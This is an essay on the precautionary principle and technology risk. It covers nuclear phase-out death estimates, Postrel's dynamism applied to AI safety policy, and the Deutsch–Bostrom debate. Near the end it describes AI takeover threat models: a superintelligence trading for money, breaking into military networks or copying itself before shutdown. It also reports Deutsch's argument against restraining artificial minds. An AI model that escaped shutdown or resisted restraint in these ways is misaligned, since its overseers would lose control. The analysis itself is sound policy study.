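Steel defends the principle as a practical rule for choosing policies. In his account, each version specifies a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a remedy. For instance, a government might restrict any activity that could cause a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. To answer Sunstein, Steel adds a requirement of proportionality, which consists of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version may not recommend both for and against the same precaution. Efficiency means that if several precautions pass this test, people should choose the less costly ones.

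Climate change is his main illustration. It could severely harm many millions of people, which he counts as catastrophic. A carbon tax strong enough to help would lower world output in 2050 by an estimated 1 to 3.5 percent, which he does not count as catastrophic. The rule therefore recommends the tax without also forbidding it. An overnight ban on all fossil fuels might itself cause a catastrophe, and so fail the test.

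Steel rejects two simpler repairs. Some writers would ignore any danger for which the evidence falls below a fixed standard, but the evidence for a precaution's side effects may meet that standard too. The philosopher Per Sandin suggested judging a precaution only by the danger that prompted it. By that test, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is being cautious about infection, even if the drugs encourage resistant bacteria. Steel sees no reason to leave out resistance when deciding how surgeons in general should prescribe antibiotics, and thinks Sandin's suggestion supports Sunstein's complaint that people fixate on one threat at a time.

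Proportionality removes the paradox, but much then depends on what counts as a "catastrophe". Neil Manson, who reviewed Steel's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objected that Steel never explains what makes something a health catastrophe or an economic one, or how to compare the two. Manson also feared that Steel's approach would count the same harm two or three times, because cautious scientists would report to cautious regulators who applied a cautious rule.

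### Nuclear power after Fukushima

Sunstein used nuclear power as an example but did not estimate deaths. Economists produced estimates after March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan.

Japanese utilities shut down their other reactors over the following fourteen months and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the effects in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). Prices rose by as much as 38 percent, depending on how much each region had relied on nuclear power. The economists estimated how much people cut their electricity use in response, and how many more died in very cold weather as a result. They attributed at least 1,280 deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. Those cities held 28 percent of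 the population, so the same rate across Japan would mean about 4,600 deaths.

The economists used a count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant and a projection of about 130 eventual deaths from radiation. The evacuation was also a precaution, so the two precautions together probably killed far more people than the radiation will. The figure for prices is uncertain because the government was also urging people to save electricity at the time, and large cities may not be typical.

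Germany's government closed eight of its seventeen reactors in 2011 and the last of them in 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used machine learning and hourly power plant records to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They estimated that the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year. They put the total cost at $12 billion a year, with over 70 percent of it from these deaths. The version they published in 2022 gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion.

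The early closures look like a mistake as a way of saving lives. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 14,000 years, and four of them, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, had suffered accidents that released large amounts of radiation. At that rate, one accident for every 3,500 years of operation, eight reactors would have such an accident about once in 440 years. To match 1,100 deaths a year from pollution, the accident would have to kill about 480,000 people, or 120,000 if the economists overestimated the pollution deaths fourfold. United Nations agencies expected up to 4,000 deaths among the people most exposed to radiation from Chernobyl, and several estimates for Europe as a whole run to tens of thousands. The calculation leaves out abandoned land and nuclear waste.

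The strong rule forbids both running the reactors and closing them, so it can't settle the question. Steel's version can, but its answer depends on how people define the harm. Suppose a government restricts anything that could plausibly kill thousands of people. The rule then counts against the reactors, but also against replacing them with coal, so immediate closure fails the consistency test. Building higher flood defences or closing the coal plants first would pass. Now suppose the government restricts only what could make a city uninhabitable in a single accident. Coal smoke could not do that, so immediate closure passes the consistency test even though the smoke would kill 1,100 people a year.

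### Consistent rules that block invention

General stasis can be consistent too. A government could forbid every new technology until its inventor had proved it harmless, while exempting everything already in use and the government's own decisions. Sunstein could object that the exemption is arbitrary because old dangers kill people just as new ones do, but an arbitrary rule need not contradict itself. Critics need evidence of what the blocked inventions would have been worth to defeat this version, which Wildavsky tried to supply.

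The paralysis argument therefore defeats the strong rule only when people apply the rule without exceptions, to regulation and inaction as well as to inventions. It does not count against Principle 15, which lets governments weigh the cost of a measure, or against targeted risk reduction, as long as somebody checks the remedy's effects. Ahteensuu (2007) distinguishes the claim that the principle itself is flawed from the claim that people should not use it for a particular decision. The estimates from Japan and Germany support only the second claim, and they do so because economists could measure the harm on both sides. For a technology that nobody has built yet, there are no hourly records, and a government has to choose its rule before it knows whether the deaths will come from the technology or from restricting it.

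## Dynamism and stasis: Postrel's framework from 1998 to its use on AI

In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), Virginia Postrel, then editor of the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued that left and right no longer explained disputes about trade, immigration and technology. She proposed a division between dynamism and stasis instead. She defined dynamism as evolution through variation, feedback and adaptation, and stasis as "a regulated, engineered world". The distinction applies to the kind of rules a government chooses when it cannot foresee what an invention will do. The framework entered the debate about AI in 2025, when Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, used it to criticize some safety proposals and defend others.

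### Reactionaries and technocrats

In early 1995 the American debate programme *Crossfire* invited Jeremy Rifkin, a left-wing campaigner against biotechnology, to discuss the future. Pat Buchanan, the conservative co-host, was supposed to oppose him, but the two agreed that the high-tech economy was destroying jobs. The year before, both had signed a letter against a world trade agreement, along with the feminist Gloria Steinem and the antifeminist Phyllis Schlafly. In 1998 the Sierra Club, an environmental group, held a vote on whether to support a drastic cut in immigration. Members rejected the proposal by 60 percent to 40, but several leading environmentalists backed it.

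Postrel attributed these alliances to a shared dread of a future that nobody controls. She divided stasists into two groups. Reactionaries value stability and want to restore a real or imagined past, such as the self-sufficient village or the factory town. Technocrats value control and welcome change as long as experts plan it, as when American officials in 1974 proposed to ration petrol at 41, 37 or 33 gallons a month, depending on the quality of local public transport. The alliances are weak evidence for a new political division, since people can sign the same letter for different reasons. Postrel called the alliances fragile because stasists cannot agree on which fixed future they want.

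Postrel's "stasis" is broader than general stasis because it includes technological progress directed by officials. In her interview with Hersey in *Celebrating Progress and Combating Complacency*, she described how Louis XIV's minister Colbert paid scientists to improve dyes while ordering dyers to follow approved methods. Dyers who had to follow those methods had little chance of discovering better ones.

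Postrel also argued that technocrats create regulatory powers that reactionaries then use. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped most sales of silicone breast implants after a campaign by feminists and critics of technology. Its commissioner explained that manufacturers had to demonstrate safety and the agency did not have to prove harm. Later evidence partly supports Postrel. In 1999 an Institute of Medicine committee found no good evidence that implants caused the immune diseases that had alarmed the public, and the FDA allowed general sales again in 2006. But in 2011 the agency reported a link between implants and a rare lymphoma, and in 2019 one manufacturer withdrew the textured models that most often caused it. Long use by many women revealed this danger to doctors, as trial and error is supposed to do, but some of the women died.

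Postrel's definition of dynamism requires feedback as well as novelty. The Mises Review missed this when it objected that "some changes are good, others bad", so it makes no sense to ask whether anyone favours change as such. In *Defending Dynamism and Getting Stuff Done* (2022), Postrel made the same correction to a columnist who had called Elon Musk a dynamist. She argued that criticism and competition matter because many new ideas are bad. She regards learning as the central dynamist value.

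### Five features of dynamist rules

Opponents of regulation often face the charge that they want no rules at all. Postrel wanted rules of a particular kind, and Reason's *The Bonds of Life*, which she adapted from the book, lists five features:

1. **They let individuals and groups act on their own knowledge.** New York State broke this rule in 1966, when it required the London hairdresser Vidal Sassoon to pass a test in finger waving and reverse pincurls, the old-fashioned styling that his precision cuts had replaced.
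2. **They apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways.** The internet's basic protocols move packets of data whatever the packets contain, so they later carried services that their designers had never imagined.
3. **They permit commitments that people can understand, rely on and enforce.** The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto imagined owning a button machine and having a friend who knew the customers. Without a court to enforce their agreement, the friend would go into business with a less skilled relative.
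4. **They protect criticism, competition and feedback.** Toyota learned in 1970 that Volkswagen could change the dies on a large press in two hours, half the time Toyota needed. Its engineers eventually did it in three minutes.
5. **They provide a framework within which people can create competing, more specific rules.** Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, worked out a rota that gives each boat two turns a year at every site. National law allows such arrangements, and local officials accept the list of sites each year.

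Postrel's dynamism requires a capable state, with courts that enforce contracts and police who protect critics from violence. She told Kabaservice (2025), in *The libertarian prophet of the abundance movement, with Virginia Postrel*, that she is not an anarchist and does not consider the state the enemy. She also distinguished her dynamism from the "American dynamism" of Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, which she associates with new technology for defence and law enforcement.

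Her framework nevertheless counts against many targeted measures as well as general stasis. She criticized the rule that every car must have air bags, because regulators would not let frightened drivers disconnect them without a medical reason. By the same reasoning, a law requiring a carbon monoxide alarm in every home with a boiler is technocratic. But the gas can also seep into the flat next door, whose owner never agreed to the risk. None of the five features deals directly with harm to outsiders, though the fourth comes close. Postrel said it meant, among other things, that nobody may run experiments while "insulated from the effects of failure".

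### Joy's relinquishment and More's tests

Two years after Postrel's book, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were too dangerous for trial and error. All three might produce things that copy themselves, so one accident or attack could spread without limit. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but Joy expected that small groups would eventually need only knowledge to misuse the newer technologies. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He wanted inspections to verify it and a code of conduct requiring scientists to refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction.

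Joy, a leading software designer, was hardly a reactionary, and he named specific fields. But those fields include much of modern medicine and manufacturing. Limits on knowledge also conflict with Postrel's fourth feature, because scientists cannot correct mistakes in a subject they are not allowed to study. Joy's main precedent was narrower than his proposal. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and most governments later joined a 1972 treaty against them, but biologists kept studying the same germs to make vaccines.

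The philosopher Max More, a founder of the Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits, published a rival to the precautionary principle in 2004. His proactionary principle puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology. They must meet several tests:

- They rely on the available science and disclose how they made their forecasts.
- They count the benefits that a restriction would prevent, and compare it with the alternatives, including doing nothing.
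- They judge technological risks by the same standard as natural ones.
- They deal with proven dangers before hypothetical ones.
- They consider a restriction only if the harm is both severe and reasonably probable, and keep the restriction in proportion to it.
- They set a time to review the decision.

Several of these tests resemble Steel's later requirement that precautions be proportionate. The main difference is where the burden of proof falls, which matters most for new dangers. In 1974, CFC damage to the ozone layer was still hypothetical, so More's principle would have put proven dangers first. The principle also gives unclear advice about extinction. A danger with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people would kill 8 million in expectation, but 1 in 1,000 may not count as reasonably probable. More also favoured the measures with the highest expected value and gave irreversible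 harms priority over temporary ones, which would support acting. Anyone applying the principle to such a danger must decide which test comes first.

### Toner's application to AI

People who worry about AI are often accused of hating technology or fearing all risk. Toner (2025), in *We’re Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, thought both accusations missed the mark, since the people she knew were enthusiasts for new technology who liked bets with a small chance of a huge payoff. What really irritated their critics, she suggested, was the stasism of some of their proposals. She gave these examples:

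- In 2023 many specialists in existential risk wanted developers to obtain a licence before training the most capable models. Toner helped to run two workshops on the idea, which concluded that it was not feasible at the time.
- Nonproliferation policies try to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous AI in few hands.
- Many safety advocates long assumed that the world would be safer with fewer leading AI projects, and perhaps with only one. A few projects could coordinate more easily, and governments could supervise them more easily.
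- Some people plan backwards from a "theory of victory", usually one in which a single project builds the first AI with general human-level abilities. They seldom work out what should happen next.

She also disliked Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which considers worldwide surveillance as a defence against inventions that would destroy civilization by default.

Toner did not conclude that dynamists should oppose AI safety. Extinction would end a dynamic society, and so could AI systems taking over, a small group using AI to seize and keep power, or people gradually losing the ability to direct their own affairs. A government that prevented these disasters by concentrating power in itself would also fail to preserve a dynamic society.

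Toner's argument assumes that dynamism requires human agency. Postrel does not address this directly, but Toner infers from her book that she would not celebrate an economy in which corporations invent and compete while most people cannot take part. If so, an inventive economy of machines that had killed or sidelined everyone would not count as dynamic either. Toner concedes that without this assumption, dynamism leads naturally to effective accelerationism. Followers of Postrel therefore have their own reason to fear an AI takeover, even though they often sound like Jezos and bayeslord, who profess no particular loyalty to biological life.

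Toner admitted she had few solutions but found several existing ideas that fit Postrel's rules. Transparency and whistleblower protections give people information to act on, help them hold companies to their commitments and make criticism easier. Independent auditors can check whether companies keep their promises, and several auditing schemes could compete. When anyone can download an AI model, many people can test and adapt it, though Toner wanted some precautions before developers release the most capable models. She also supported defensive accelerationism but could not match it to any of the five features.

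### Institutions that need time

The policy researcher David Manheim replied that Toner had found an important distinction, but that dynamism depends on institutions that rapid change can break. People cooperate when they expect to deal with each other again under rules they understand. If a technology keeps changing what each side can gain, the sides may no longer know what situation they are in, and agreements that once made sense collapse. Contracts and competing sets of rules therefore need a fairly predictable world. Manheim drew on Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970), which warned that overly rapid change could disorient societies.

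Manheim also thought that people confuse two kinds of progress. Houses, power lines and better logistics mostly change the world in ways that others can anticipate. A few technologies transform the conditions under which everyone else plans, and he put advanced AI and bioengineering among them. He would remove most obstacles to building, but he wanted society to decide deliberately whether to create AI smarter than people.

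One of Postrel's own examples supports Manheim. The fishers of Alanya took more than ten years of experiments to settle their rota, while the fish, boats and nets changed little. AI companies release new models every few months. But Postrel also describes how internet engineers developed successful standards while their technology was changing quickly. Manheim does not show how fast is too fast, but the engineers' mistakes were easier to reverse than the ones he fears.

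Postrel would probably distrust the collective choice Manheim wants. She criticized Al Gore for assuming, as a senator in 1986, that "we" must reach a single conclusion about genetic engineering. In her view, public participation usually gives activists who have time for meetings the power to veto other people's experiments. Manheim would have to answer that some experiments affect everyone, so letting companies proceed is also a decision on everyone's behalf.

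Postrel's comments on AI in 2025 and 2026 have mostly concerned work and culture. In *AI Slop and Human Play* (2025), she concluded that AIs cannot play but can help people play. In an interview with Lindsey (2026), *Everyday ambition, everyday abundance, with Virginia Postrel*, she expected AI to shift some employment slowly from office work to jobs that require physical presence, with winners and losers. She thought most people's fear of AI was a fear of losing their income, and added that journalists, whose industry has been shrinking for decades, make the coverage gloomier. These comments don't show whether she would accept special rules for the most dangerous systems.

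### Three proposals scored

Postrel's five features are specific enough to apply to real policies, including three on AI. The first is a 2023 proposal to require a licence to train the most capable models. The second is California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. The third is a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws aimed at AI, which the US House of Representatives passed in May 2025 and the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. The ban would have exempted general laws that treat AI like any other technology.

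| Feature | Training licence | SB 53 | Ban on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on own knowledge | No: officials must approve first | Yes: developers write their own plans | Mixed: frees developers but restrains states |
| Generic units | No: singles out one class of model | Mixed: covers firms above set levels of computing and revenue | Yes: general laws still apply |
| Reliable commitments | Mixed: binding, but officials may change the terms | Yes: developers face fines if they break their plans | Mixed: contracts stand, but states cannot enforce AI safety promises |
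| Criticism and competition | No: favours firms that can afford the process | Yes: protects whistleblowers | Mixed: eases entry but removes a source of feedback |
| Competing, nested rules | No: one authority decides for everyone | Mixed: plans may differ, but only within one state's law | No: states cannot try different rules |

The licence scores lowest, as Toner's essay would suggest. More surprisingly, a safety law scores higher than a ban on safety laws, so the framework does not always favour less regulation. Supporters of the ban could dispute the last row. A developer cannot escape California's law without giving up Californian customers, so the states are not really competing as universities do for students. One short national law might therefore be closer to what Postrel wanted than fifty state laws. The scores also give every feature equal weight, which Postrel's book does not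 justify.

A larger difficulty is that the scores don't depend on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose a licence would prevent 5 percent of the inventions society would otherwise make this century, and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would end all invention at the start of the century. If that chance is 10 percent without the licence, society can expect 90 percent of the possible inventions. With the licence it can expect 95 percent of 95 percent, or slightly more than 90 percent, so even someone who cared only about invention should narrowly prefer the licence. If the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent without the licence, the figures are 98 percent without it and about 94 percent with it, so the same person should reject it. Dynamists and risk-minimizers who disagree about the licence may therefore disagree only about how likely a catastrophe is.

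The features also can't show whether a narrow technocratic rule would protect a dynamic society. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons would score badly on them because it binds every member to the same prohibition and leaves no room for competing rules. Yet the modern biotechnology industry developed while the treaty was in force. Postrel compared good rules to a building whose foundations hardly change, so that the occupants can move the furniture whenever they like. She wanted the foundations to be very general principles, but the treaty suggests that including a few specific prohibitions can do little harm.

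The treaty also shows how such a rule can fail. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. An AI rule with effective inspections would intrude much further into ordinary research, because researchers in many fields use the same model.

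## The fallibilist objection: precaution treats future knowledge as fixed, 2003 to 2025

Dynamists want people to be free to experiment because nobody can foresee what they will learn. The British physicist David Deutsch goes further and argues that a civilization's survival depends on how fast it learns. His book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) builds on Popper's argument that nobody can predict discoveries. People who forecast a catastrophe can often describe the danger, but they cannot describe remedies that nobody has thought of, so they tend to reason as if there will be none. Deutsch recalls a warning from the 1970s that colour television could not last because the picture tubes used europium, a scarce element, to make red light. Manufacturers later replaced the tubes with flat screens.

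### Why slowing down might be dangerous

In an email exchange with Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch defined optimism as the view that all evils come from a lack of knowledge and that people can acquire the knowledge. Deutsch, in *The Principle of Optimism*, the closing part of the book's ninth chapter, explains the idea. Together with the book's history of societies that stopped changing, it gives roughly this argument:

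1. If the laws of physics permit something, then only a lack of knowledge, time or resources can prevent people from doing it.
2. The laws of physics do not forbid cures for diseases, or remedies for most other evils.
3. When people fail to prevent a disaster, the reason is therefore that they "did not know enough, in time".
4. New problems will always arise, and nobody can tell in advance which knowledge will solve them.
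5. A society that holds back the growth of knowledge will therefore sooner or later die of a problem it cannot solve.

Deutsch rejects both "blind optimism", or acting as if nothing can go wrong, and "blind pessimism", or avoiding everything not known to be safe. He equates blind pessimism with the precautionary principle, though only strong versions of the principle fit his description. He does not object to measures against particular dangers if they add to knowledge. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Walker, he said the world should be working faster on defences against asteroids and was doing too little about artificially caused pandemics.

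His evidence for step 5 is historical. He told Walker that several other human species could make campfires, which takes explanatory knowledge, and that all of them died out. Every civilization before the modern one also perished, none of them from creating too much scientific knowledge, and he thinks a little more knowledge of hygiene or irrigation would have saved them.

The record is less reassuring than it sounds, partly because nobody would be left to count an invention that had killed everyone. Inventions have also destroyed societies that did not make them. Bostrom's examples are the Neanderthals, whom better-equipped modern humans probably helped drive to extinction, and the peoples of the Americas after European ships arrived. As Deutsch says, more knowledge might have saved the victims, but other people's knowledge contributed to their deaths.

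Static societies also took centuries to die, while many proposals to slow a technology would last for years or decades. In a talk printed in the New Statesman, the British astronomer Martin Rees pointed out that the yearly risk from asteroids is no larger for us than for the Neanderthals. If a large impact happens once every 500,000 years on average, the chance of one during a 50-year pause is about 1 in 10,000. Step 5 is a strong objection to stopping for good but a weak one to a short delay, unless the delay becomes permanent or holds up a remedy for something more urgent.

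### Rees's even odds

In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees gave civilization an even chance of surviving until the twenty-second century. *Doom and Gloom by 2100* (Wakefield, 2004) reported this estimate along with Rees's fears of unleashed viruses and runaway nanotechnology. Rees compared the repeated risks of scientific progress to Russian roulette. Deutsch objected that roulette players know every possible outcome and its probability, and cannot improve their odds by thinking. Nobody knows the possible outcomes for civilization or their probabilities, because its future depends on ideas that people have yet to create.

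Deutsch gave Walker the example of someone in 1900 forecasting the world's energy supply. The forecaster would have left out nuclear power, since physicists had only just discovered radioactivity. Even one who somehow knew about it might have expected it to replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming, without foreseeing the later movement against nuclear power. Deutsch accepts a probability when a good explanation supports it, as with asteroids from the asteroid belt, whose orbits astronomers understand. He rejects Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century, because no comparable explanation supports it.

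This is a good reason to distrust the 50 percent figure, and an equally good reason to distrust forecasts of a timely remedy. Deutsch and Rees also disagreed about politics in their 2015 debate, *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment*. Rees was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics, so he could accept that a remedy was possible and still expect governments not to use it. Deutsch counts political and moral understanding as knowledge too, so in his view a government's failure to distribute a vaccine also comes from ignorance. He may be right, but that gives no reason to expect governments to learn before the plague arrives.

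### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* presents the main rival to Deutsch's view. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A ball cannot be put back once it is drawn, and Bostrom attributes the absence of a black one so far to luck.

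Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. To keep the secret, Szilard would have had to get his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. If a government had banned nuclear physics and expelled its students, the students would have tried to guess the reason. In fact a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but nobody knew that before investigating.

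The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no authority can reliably solve global problems of cooperation, and people have many different motives, including a few who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

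Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could do this:

- It lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction.
- It rewards powerful states for using their weapons, for example by making a nuclear first strike safe for the attacker.
- It tempts millions of people to do slight damage that adds up to a disaster, like a much worse form of global warming.
- It causes an accident that nobody foresaw, even though everyone was cooperating.

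Like Deutsch, Bostrom rejects halting all invention. He prefers to slow the most dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, but doubts this would work if attack stayed easier than defence for a long time.

Persuading people to be less violent would not be enough either. Suppose the number of willing attackers needed to devastate civilization with a new weapon is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on, up to a million. Halving the number of willing attackers would prevent devastation only if the required number lay between the old total and the new one. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two covers about 0.3 of a tenfold range, and there are six such ranges, so the risk falls by only about 5 percent.

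Bostrom concludes that a general defence would need extremely effective policing within countries and effective global governance between them. To show how far the policing might go, he describes a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and software alerts an officer when it detects suspicious activity. His case depends on the hypothesis being true, which he considers an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the dangers of surveillance and world government, but says that an overall judgement would have to include them.

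### Do inventions turn black balls white?

Deutsch told Walker that the urn analogy is misleading because every white ball reduces the number of black ones. For example, a new virus is less dangerous to people who already know how to make vaccines quickly. He thought fundamental science helps most because it can protect people from dangers they have not yet imagined. He concluded that people should draw balls faster, and that Bostrom's precautions would lead to totalitarianism and leave civilization less able to save itself.

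Tabarrok (2022) turned this reply into a model in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, assuming that every black ball has at least one antidote in the urn. In the simplest case, the urn holds one black ball and one white ball, which is the antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, they have an even chance of drawing the black ball first and dying, but if they draw both together, they have the antidote and survive. Tabarrok therefore argued that civilization is safer when more people invent at once.

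In a larger urn, drawing several balls at once helps little. Suppose 100 balls include one black ball and its only antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the chance that both arrive in the same draw is 9 in 99, so the black ball still comes first about 45 percent of the time. Adding antidotes helps much more. With nine different antidotes and single draws, the black ball comes before all of them only 10 percent of the time. In this model, looking for several defences against each danger therefore helps more than inventing faster.

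Tabarrok had a second argument for speed, which applies when people survive for a while after drawing a black ball. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year 10 and its antidote in year 20, with a 5 percent chance each year in between that somebody uses the technology to destroy civilization. The chance of surviving those ten years is about 60 percent. If everything happened twice as fast, the gap would last five years and the chance would rise to 77 percent. But factories, clinical trials and legislation may not speed up along with research. If deploying the antidote took ten years however fast research went, faster research would bring the danger sooner without shortening the gap.

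Bostrom's defenders made the related objection that discovering a protective technology does not put it into use. A terrorist has to release a virus only once, while a vaccine must reach people everywhere. Tabarrok answered that a technology should count as an antidote only if it is cheap enough to defeat the danger when both appear together. This definition repairs the model but makes it much less obvious that every black ball has an antidote.

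The defenders also complained that Tabarrok had presented Bostrom's conditional analysis as a recommendation. Tabarrok admitted some loose wording but maintained that surveillance would be a bad remedy even for someone who cared only about preventing catastrophe, because a global state with such powers might kill people on a similar scale. Tabarrok agreed that modest international policing of the most dangerous technologies could help, as it had with nuclear weapons.

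In an appendix to the essay, Tabarrok tries to estimate the danger from the record of past inventions. He guessed that people have made between 220 million and a billion inventions and discoveries. If the larger figure is right, the chance of catastrophe could have been as high as 7 in 100,000 for every 100,000 inventions, and humanity would still have had an even chance of surviving this long. Tabarrok then projected that people might make 3 billion inventions a year two centuries from now. At the same rate of risk, they would have only a 12 percent chance of surviving one such year. This calculation uses an upper limit on the risk and is not a forecast, but it means that a long run of safe inventions is poor evidence that much faster invention would be safe.

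### Remedies that come too late

Critics of Deutsch's optimism can build on the words "in time" in his definition. A soluble problem has a solution, but people may find it a year after they needed it. Deutsch makes a similar distinction between a hard problem and one that people are unlikely to solve. His example is President Kennedy's promise to reach the moon using metal alloys that nobody had yet invented. The engineers succeeded, but if they had failed, other engineers would still have been alive to try again.

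He also retells a story about a condemned prisoner who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. In that year the king might die, or the prisoner might escape or learn a trick that makes the horse seem to talk. The prisoner is right to hope for an idea he cannot yet imagine. But he was going to be executed anyway, so he risked nothing by making the promise. A civilization deciding whether to release a dangerous technology can usually do something safer while it looks for a new idea.

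Defence may also be harder than attack. Deutsch told Walker that defenders have a natural advantage because a few people might try to destroy civilization while a great many could work on countermeasures. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if it were easy and no punishment could deter them. That makes at least 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose each of them tries once and one success is enough to devastate civilization. For the defenders to have a 90 percent chance of stopping them all, each attempt could have no more than about a 1 in 76,000 chance of succeeding. The defenders would regain their advantage if one measure defeated every attempt at once, as a vaccine might if everyone had taken it beforehand.

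Nielsen argues that whether a recipe for ruin works depends partly on what else people have already invented. Long-range nuclear missiles, for instance, would have been less dangerous if effective missile shields had come first. He calls a recipe "dominant" if almost no defence could stop it. A cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface would be an example, though he finds it implausible. He is more worried about self-replicating machines that are easy to make and hard to stop. If a dominant recipe exists, step 5 of Deutsch's argument fails for the research that leads to it, because more knowledge would bring the disaster but no defence.

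Nielsen's essay also raises a difficulty for Deutsch's rule that people should act on good explanations. Szilard and Albert Einstein could explain to President Roosevelt how uranium might release enormous energy. Nielsen thinks such explanations are hard to give for an artificial superintelligence, a machine far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If a person can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning may also lead people to avert the disaster, and cautious people will hesitate to publish a detailed plan for killing everyone. Critics can fairly reply that anyone could defend an imaginary danger in the same way. The difficulty shows only that the lack of a detailed account is weak evidence of safety.

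### Artificial minds and later chances to intervene

Deutsch's fallibilism leads him to oppose restraints on artificial minds. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he argues that human minds are universal, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. On this view, a machine that could create new explanations might think faster and remember more, but it would be the same basic kind of person. In a 2012 *Aeon* essay, he argued that society needs good ideas to defeat bad ones, whatever hardware they run on, and called enslaving all intelligence a catastrophic mistake. People's idea of what is good needs constant correction, so designers who fixed it permanently in a machine would preserve their errors. He distinguishes such minds from programs that merely carry out a task, so his objection does not apply to safety limits on an autopilot.

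His moral point would be serious if the machines were persons, but it does not show that they would be safe. Human societies restrain people who are about to hurt others, and a machine, unlike a human criminal, might be able to make a thousand copies of itself overnight. Nielsen thinks the more important question is how much power a superintelligence would have, or would give to whoever commands it. Thinking much faster than people might give it a great deal of power, even if people could understand each of its thoughts given enough time. Fallibilists also have to accept that they may be wrong about what the machines are like, and wrongly releasing one might be harder to correct than wrongly restraining it.

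Some optimists expect to have several later chances to correct such a mistake. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the checkpoints for intervention argument. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, let it control the resources it needs, automate the economy, give it access to dangerous weapons and fail to switch it off. They could intervene at each of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker was referring to the first when he advised people not to build a malevolent, all-powerful computer.

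Swoboda and colleagues think checkpoints are unreliable once a superintelligence exists, because it might make money by trading, break into military networks, or copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to turn it off. They find the checkpoint before construction more promising, but it requires developers to recognize a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. New abilities have appeared in AI systems without warning, and researchers' explanations of what happens inside them can be plausible but wrong. When an open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause, no leading laboratory joined it. The objection to late checkpoints assumes a machine that is already hostile and extremely capable, so it does not cover weaker systems that people can still shut down. If the best chance to intervene comes before construction, the checkpoint argument favours precaution at that stage,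 which its supporters usually oppose.

### Test first or deploy now

A simple example shows how much a chance to learn is worth. Suppose a new technology will bring a gain of 10 if safe and a loss of 100 if not. The developers can deploy it now, or first run a perfect test, at a loss of 2, and deploy only if the technology passes. Let *q* be the chance that the technology is unsafe.

- Deploying now is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 10 − 110*q*.
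- Testing first is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 2, or 8 − 10*q*.
- Never deploying is worth 0.

Testing is better than deploying now when 8 − 10*q* is greater than 10 − 110*q*, that is, when *q* is above 2 percent. Testing always reduces the payoff by 2, and it prevents a loss of 100 with probability *q*.

| Chance of disaster | Deploy now | Test first | Never deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 8.9 | 7.9 | 0 |
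| 2 percent | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0 |
| 5 percent | 4.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 10 percent | −1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50 percent | −45 | 3 | 0 |

Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. At a 5 percent chance of disaster, the test improves the expected result by 3. It also lets people use more inventions, because a technology is worth continuing until *q* reaches 80 percent, whereas without a test they should give it up once *q* passes about 9 percent. An optimist about technology therefore has good reason to want the test.

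Deutsch would object that nobody can know *q* for an invention that depends on future knowledge. But the developers must still decide whether to run the test, and if they skip it, they are acting as if *q* were below 2 percent.

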